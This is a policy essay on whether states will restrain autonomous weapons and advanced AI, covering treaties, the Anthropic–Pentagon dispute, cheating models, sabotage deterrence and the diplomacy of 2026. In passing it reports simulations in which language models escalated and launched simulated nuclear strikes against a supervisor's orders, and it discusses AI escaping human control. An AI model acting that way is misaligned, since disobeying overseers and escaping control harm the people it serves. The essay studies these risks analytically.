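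They did give up one option that a few strategists valued: an automatic system that could retaliate even if a surprise attack had killed the country's leaders. Such a system might help deter an attack, and in 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, recommended building one. But it would add little for the United States, because submarines that survive an attack already make retaliation likely. China has fewer submarines and might gain more, but its leaders have always kept tight personal control of nuclear weapons.

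A year later, the United States voted against a UN resolution that asked nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans kept ultimate control over their nuclear weapons. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States had already promised Beijing much the same thing, so fear of losing a military advantage is unlikely to explain the vote. The new Trump administration's dislike of international rules for AI is a better explanation. Governments can refuse even a restraint that would barely limit their forces, for reasons unrelated to a weapon's military value.

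### Watts's forecast

Watts (2016) applied his model to these weapons in *Autonomous weapons*, published ten years before the Geneva conference. He found that some of their qualities made regulation easier and others made it harder. He concluded that the obstacles, "especially uncertainty as to effectiveness", were stronger, and that states were unlikely to accept either a ban or a widely ratified treaty in the immediate future.

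The forecast has held up well, but the reason he emphasised looks less convincing. Governments banned gas shells and bombing from balloons in 1899 despite uncertainty. Uncertainty may make a government reluctant to commit itself, or it may make a promise seem to give up little, so we cannot predict much from it unless we know what the government expects.

Since 2016, war has removed some of the uncertainty. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle to a treaty, agreement should have become easier as governments learned more. More governments now support a treaty, but the military powers have learned that drones work and that jamming can stop remotely piloted ones. These powers now resist a treaty more because they expect autonomous weapons to be useful than because they are uncertain. The marginality thesis explains this resistance better than Watts's original explanation does.

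### Does effectiveness change public opinion?

Campaigners often argue that the public finds autonomous weapons repugnant. In a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent of Americans opposed them and 26 per cent supported them. Michael Horowitz, in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), objected that such surveys asked about the weapons without context. He ran two experiments in which he described different circumstances to different groups of Americans. Those who read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons were significantly more willing to develop them too. Respondents were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

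In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka used a large American sample to test three possible reasons why people oppose autonomous weapons: the weapons might make more mistakes than people, nobody might be responsible for those mistakes, and being killed by a machine might violate human dignity. Beliefs about mistakes had a significant effect on opposition, but there was limited evidence that concern for dignity increased it.

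Both studies suggest that many people would drop their opposition to autonomous weapons if the weapons performed well, so this opposition is weaker than a true taboo. But the two studies measure different kinds of performance. Someone who accepts a machine because it makes fewer mistakes may be trying to spare civilians, which is a moral reason. Horowitz's finding about protecting troops is closer to military value, which is what the marginality thesis is about.

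### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government has also resisted limits that one of its suppliers proposed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems.

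Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

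The Pentagon was willing to lose a leading AI supplier rather than accept the limits, so it clearly valued its freedom of action. That does not prove it wanted Claude for autonomous weapons. A defence ministry might object to any company restricting how its forces fight, even if it had no plans for the forbidden use. Anthropic's limits would also have restricted American forces without restricting Russian or Chinese ones, so the dispute cannot show how the United States would respond to a treaty that bound all three countries.

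## General-purpose advanced AI

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about two possible uses of a product that has many others. The same AI model can write software for a bank, help a chemist plan an experiment and suggest targets to an air force. While states that gave up blinding lasers lost one way of disabling a soldier, a state that gave up advanced AI would lose tools for business and research as well as for war. The marginality thesis is only about military value, so it probably understates how hard it would be to agree on a ban on advanced AI.

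How much states would lose depends on what the ban covers. Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on every military use of AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but that states might ban particular uses. The most ambitious proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses the best human experts at almost every task. They would stop companies from building more powerful systems but leave existing ones in use, so states would give up only the advantage of new systems over old ones. That advantage may be enormous, but it is smaller than the value of AI as a whole.

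### Evidence of its value

Recent work on encryption suggests how easily research at companies that sell office assistants could produce military power. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A country that could read its enemies' messages would have an advantage that few weapons could match.

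Armed forces are also buying the technology directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes attacks to commanders, as well as partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces relies on AI to interpret incoming information quickly.

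Even governments that worry about AI want more of it. The Paris Call, a safety declaration that six governments and ten companies signed in November 2026, describes AI as an unprecedented driver of "economic, scientific, and social progress" (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). Two weeks later, participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Supporters of the mine ban had no similar need to promise poorer countries access to the weapon.

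Unreliability makes AI less valuable to an army. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In a later test of twelve newer models, researchers saw simulated nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Simulations without real stakes are weak evidence about war, but these results give generals a self-interested reason to keep people in charge.

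### A comparison with older weapons

In December 2025, Ali Dasdan compared AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He found AI harder to control on all eight points he considered.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
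| Separating civilian from military work | Partly possible | Possible, by checking uranium enrichment | Impossible |
| Checking compliance | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Software is invisible |
| Effect on reputation | Taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time available | Decades | Decades | Years |
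| Motives | Military | Military | Military and economic |

Dasdan also turns such judgments into an index of how hard cooperation is. AI scores about 3,981, while climate change and bank runs score roughly 1,000. The precision is misleading because the scores depend on his own ratings.

Dasdan's premise that chemical and biological weapons had little value is only partly right. The United States saw little value in biological weapons in 1969, and the great powers saw little in gas by 1993, but Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union thought such weapons well worth having. Because those three governments also broke the bans, this correction gives little reason to hope for restraint on AI, and the history supports Dasdan's conclusion better than his premise does.

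Some of the other contrasts are too sharp. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years, although the table lists biological weapons as having visible facilities. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it had no inspections, so poor verification does not rule out an agreement, though it may rule out an effective one. States first banned gas shells in 1899, before any army had them, but Dasdan dates chemical arms control from 1925 to 1993 to show that negotiators had decades.

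Three of the eight rows also depend on AI being useful to both businesses and armies. Dasdan is right that this fact matters most. He argues that a country could stop military AI only by stopping economic AI, since both use the same models, methods and chips. This is a strong argument against a ban on developing AI, but a much weaker one against a rule on one use, such as keeping people in control of nuclear launches, because that rule would not restrict businesses.

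### What the ban model predicts

The basic thesis predicts that states will not ban advanced AI while they find it useful, though they may ban uses that nobody wants. If the United States and China agreed to stop training models that their companies and armed forces wanted, and kept to the agreement for several years, that would be a better counterexample than any ban since 1868.

The model of a mutual ban, which explained how the missile treaties could work, is less conclusive about AI. In that model, a state that cheats loses the benefits of the ban once its rival finds out. AI could change this in two opposite ways.

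The first country to build superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage, for example by disabling its rivals' weapons. Its rivals could not then punish it, so a ban would hold only if they could discover the project before it was finished. Alternatively, the system might escape control and harm everyone, including the country that built it. A government that expected this would have little temptation to cheat, however powerful the system was.

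An invented example shows how much a government's incentive to cheat depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. Suppose it values winning at 100 and expects to lose 900 if anyone's system escapes control. If it puts the chance of losing control at p, completing a secret project is worth 100(1 − p) − 900p to it, which is 100 if p is zero, 50 if p is 5 per cent, and zero if p is 10 per cent. Suppose also that rivals who discover the project in time stop it and impose a penalty. The table gives the smallest penalty that would make cheating unprofitable.

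| Believed chance of losing control | Rivals catch 1 project in 10 | Rivals catch 5 in 10 | Rivals catch 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 11 |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 6 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that dismisses the danger of losing control will cheat unless its rivals are very likely to catch it or can hurt it badly. A government that puts the danger at 10 per cent has nothing to gain by cheating, even without inspectors. The exact level of danger at which cheating stops being worthwhile means little, since it depends on the invented values. If losing control were only as bad as winning is good, that level would rise to 50 per cent.

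The table also assumes that the rival is obeying the ban. Suppose instead that the government is sure its rival is building the system, still puts the danger at 10 per cent, and would lose 100 if the rival won. If it holds back, its expected loss is 180: 90 from the rival's likely victory and 90 from the danger. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, its possible gains and losses from the race cancel out, leaving only the expected loss of 90 from the danger. Joining is therefore better unless a race would more than double the risk. So a government that would keep a ban it trusted would race if it did not trust the ban.

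This exposes a problem in Dasdan's argument. He claims that each country does best by accelerating no matter what the others do. But he also claims that the winner of a hasty race would probably lose control of its system, so even the winner would be worse off. If the second claim is true and leaders believe it, a country does better to hold back when its rivals hold back, and its main problem is being sure that they will. Dasdan concedes that leaders may discount the danger, in which case he lowers AI's score to about 1,000.

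### How soon would anybody notice?

When a permanent advantage is at stake, the delay in detecting a secret project matters only relative to the time the project needs. A six-month delay is tolerable if the project takes three years, but it makes the ban worthless if the project takes four months.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but as Dasdan points out, a government could attribute the electricity to scientific computing or ordinary internet services. Better methods also reduce the computing power a given model needs. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading models at certain kinds of reasoning with far more efficient training. A limit on computing power would therefore have to become stricter over time, or smaller and less visible projects would eventually be able to train equally capable models without exceeding it.

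Judging what a model can do is harder than finding the computers that trained it. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can check, while researchers have no accepted way to examine an AI system and show in advance that it will be harmful. Negotiators could partly avoid this problem by limiting things inspectors can count, such as specialised chips, much as the 1972 agreement limited missile silos instead of missiles.

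### Proposals for a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everybody, including its builders. They want an international treaty to halt its development, with close monitoring of advanced chips. A government that fully accepted their argument would have no reason to cheat, but monitoring would still be necessary because many governments and companies do not accept it.

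*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement by the institute's researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. Current, safe applications would remain legal, so states would give up less by joining. Verification is central to the draft because the parties would not trust each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

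The research ban would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because a few people running modest experiments may be able to develop a better training method, whereas a large training run needs a building full of chips. The draft has to cover such research because a good enough method would let a country train a forbidden system within the limit on computing power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how rivals might restrain one another without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain control over the others through superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, each country would avoid starting such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors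 say they are not recommending attacks but analysing a form of deterrence that may soon exist between the major powers.

Their idea addresses the problem of a permanent winner, because the punishment comes before the project is finished. But it depends on early discovery as much as a treaty does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Its historical examples include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These precedents are discouraging, since the attacks delayed Iran's programme without ending it, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

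*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises another difficulty. If countries learned to protect their AI projects from hackers and spies, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. That would be dangerously unstable, because a government might wrongly doubt that its rival would risk a war over a data centre.

Sabotage and inspection also interfere with each other. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is unusually severe here, because a treaty inspector who records the location of every large data centre is also compiling a list of targets. A country that fears attack has good reason to hide its computers or put them underground, even if it is obeying the treaty. Its rivals may then take the secrecy as evidence of cheating, as the United States did with Iraq in the 1990s.

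### Can anybody slow a valuable technology?

The AI researcher Katja Grace disputes the assumption that nobody can slow the development of advanced AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists technologies that regulators, scientists or public opinion have held back despite large benefits, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. She also thinks people are too quick to describe AI as an arms race, since an uncontrollable system would not benefit whoever built it first.

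Grace's examples refute the idea that economic value alone makes restraint impossible. But few of the technologies would have given a rival country a decisive military advantage, and national regulators imposed many of the restrictions without any international agreement. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 without fearing that France would use its reactors to dominate Europe, whereas American officials fear what China might do with AI.

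Fujimoto and Benz favour arms control for advanced AI but think it may be too early. Private companies lead development, the technology advances faster than diplomats can negotiate, and governments are still deciding what they want to do with it. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries start by sharing information about military AI research, which would require little of them and might build trust but would not place limits on anyone.

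Others doubt that a slowdown is needed or suspect the motives of those who ask for one. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings should be taken seriously but should not become an excuse for entrenching American companies. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. This suspicion has some basis, because a halt now would leave the United States with the strongest models.

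### Promises of shared restraint in 2026

Governments took up all these questions in the autumn of 2026. Some of their measures aimed at shared restraint, in which a state accepts limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on others'. Others aimed at denial, in which a state tries to hold back a rival while continuing its own work. Only shared restraint can count against the marginality thesis, because a state that values a technology has good reason to deny it to a rival.

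The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the broadest appeal for shared restraint. In September he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At the Barbados summit on 23 November he asked countries to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify those risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. These measures are roughly what the model requires, but Guterres has no power to impose them.

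The Paris Call of 9 November set no binding limits. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands among the signatories, along with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised to work towards a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The Call set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

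If the thesis is right, the two countries with the most to lose would be expected to stay out. But they also stayed out of a declaration that would have required them to give up very little, so fear of losing a military advantage does not fully explain their decisions. The Trump administration has objected to international AI rules in general.

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) explains such weak agreements differently. He argues that early rules for any new technology tend to be shallow because its effects are uncertain and a few countries have most of the capacity. By the time cooperation becomes easier, companies and institutions have grown around the technology, and governments mostly harden the rules they already have. His examples are nuclear power and synthetic biology, so the pattern does not depend on military value. If he is right, the vague wording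 of 2026 may shape what states can agree on much later.

The US government preferred to leave restraint to companies. In late September, AI executives who met at the White House signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves (Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026)). Such an accord does not reassure a company that suspects its competitors of cheating, and it does not cover Chinese companies.

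The United States and China have discussed limits. In September Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

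Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. However, China's record of the meeting adds little detail, and "involved" could mean only that a person takes a few seconds to approve a machine's suggestion. Such a loose agreement would let both militaries keep almost everything they want.

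### A warning from Beijing

A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The essay warned that AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

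The essay matters because a government that believes the warning should be less tempted to break a ban. But it does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may think it reflects the journal's view rather than a change in policy. jacquesthibs also reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which suggests that the company does not expect Beijing to stop it. His impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but have thought less about superintelligence.

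Chinese policymakers have nevertheless been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. They may fear losing control of AI while suspecting that Americans are exploiting that fear. Some American executives call for a slowdown while their companies keep building. In the model, both responses would be reasonable for somebody who takes the danger seriously but does not trust the other side to stop.

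### Chip controls and the request to pause code-breaking research

The clearest limits of 2026 were those the United States placed on China. On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the change in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been using data centres abroad to use Nvidia chips without importing them.

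These controls are a form of denial, since American companies can still buy the same chips. They suggest that Washington considers advanced AI valuable enough to risk a quarrel with China over it. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes about chips remained unresolved in Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could test the two countries' fragile détente.

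Denying China advanced chips can make shared restraint harder. If the controls widen China's disadvantage, Beijing has more reason to refuse a halt that would make the gap permanent. But licensing also creates records of who has advanced chips, and treaty inspectors would need similar records. The United States would have to accept the same scrutiny of its own companies before China could regard those records as arms control.

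The reported request from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that AI companies pause their work on encryption is the case that looks most like a government giving up a useful capability. The Trump administration asked for the pause after the companies reported their progress, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them complied. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat and that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause. The NSA was by then considering much wider restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

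A government that asks its own companies to slow down because their work is too powerful does not fit the simple thesis. But intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. Meselson made a similar argument against the American biological weapons programme. The United States also depends on encryption to protect its own banks, companies and armed forces, so it could lose a great deal if the methods spread.

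According to a New York Times report that the news site Digg summarised in December 2026, the NSA also wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The United States would then continue the research under closer control and make it harder for China to obtain. The request did not involve an agreement with China or any other rival.
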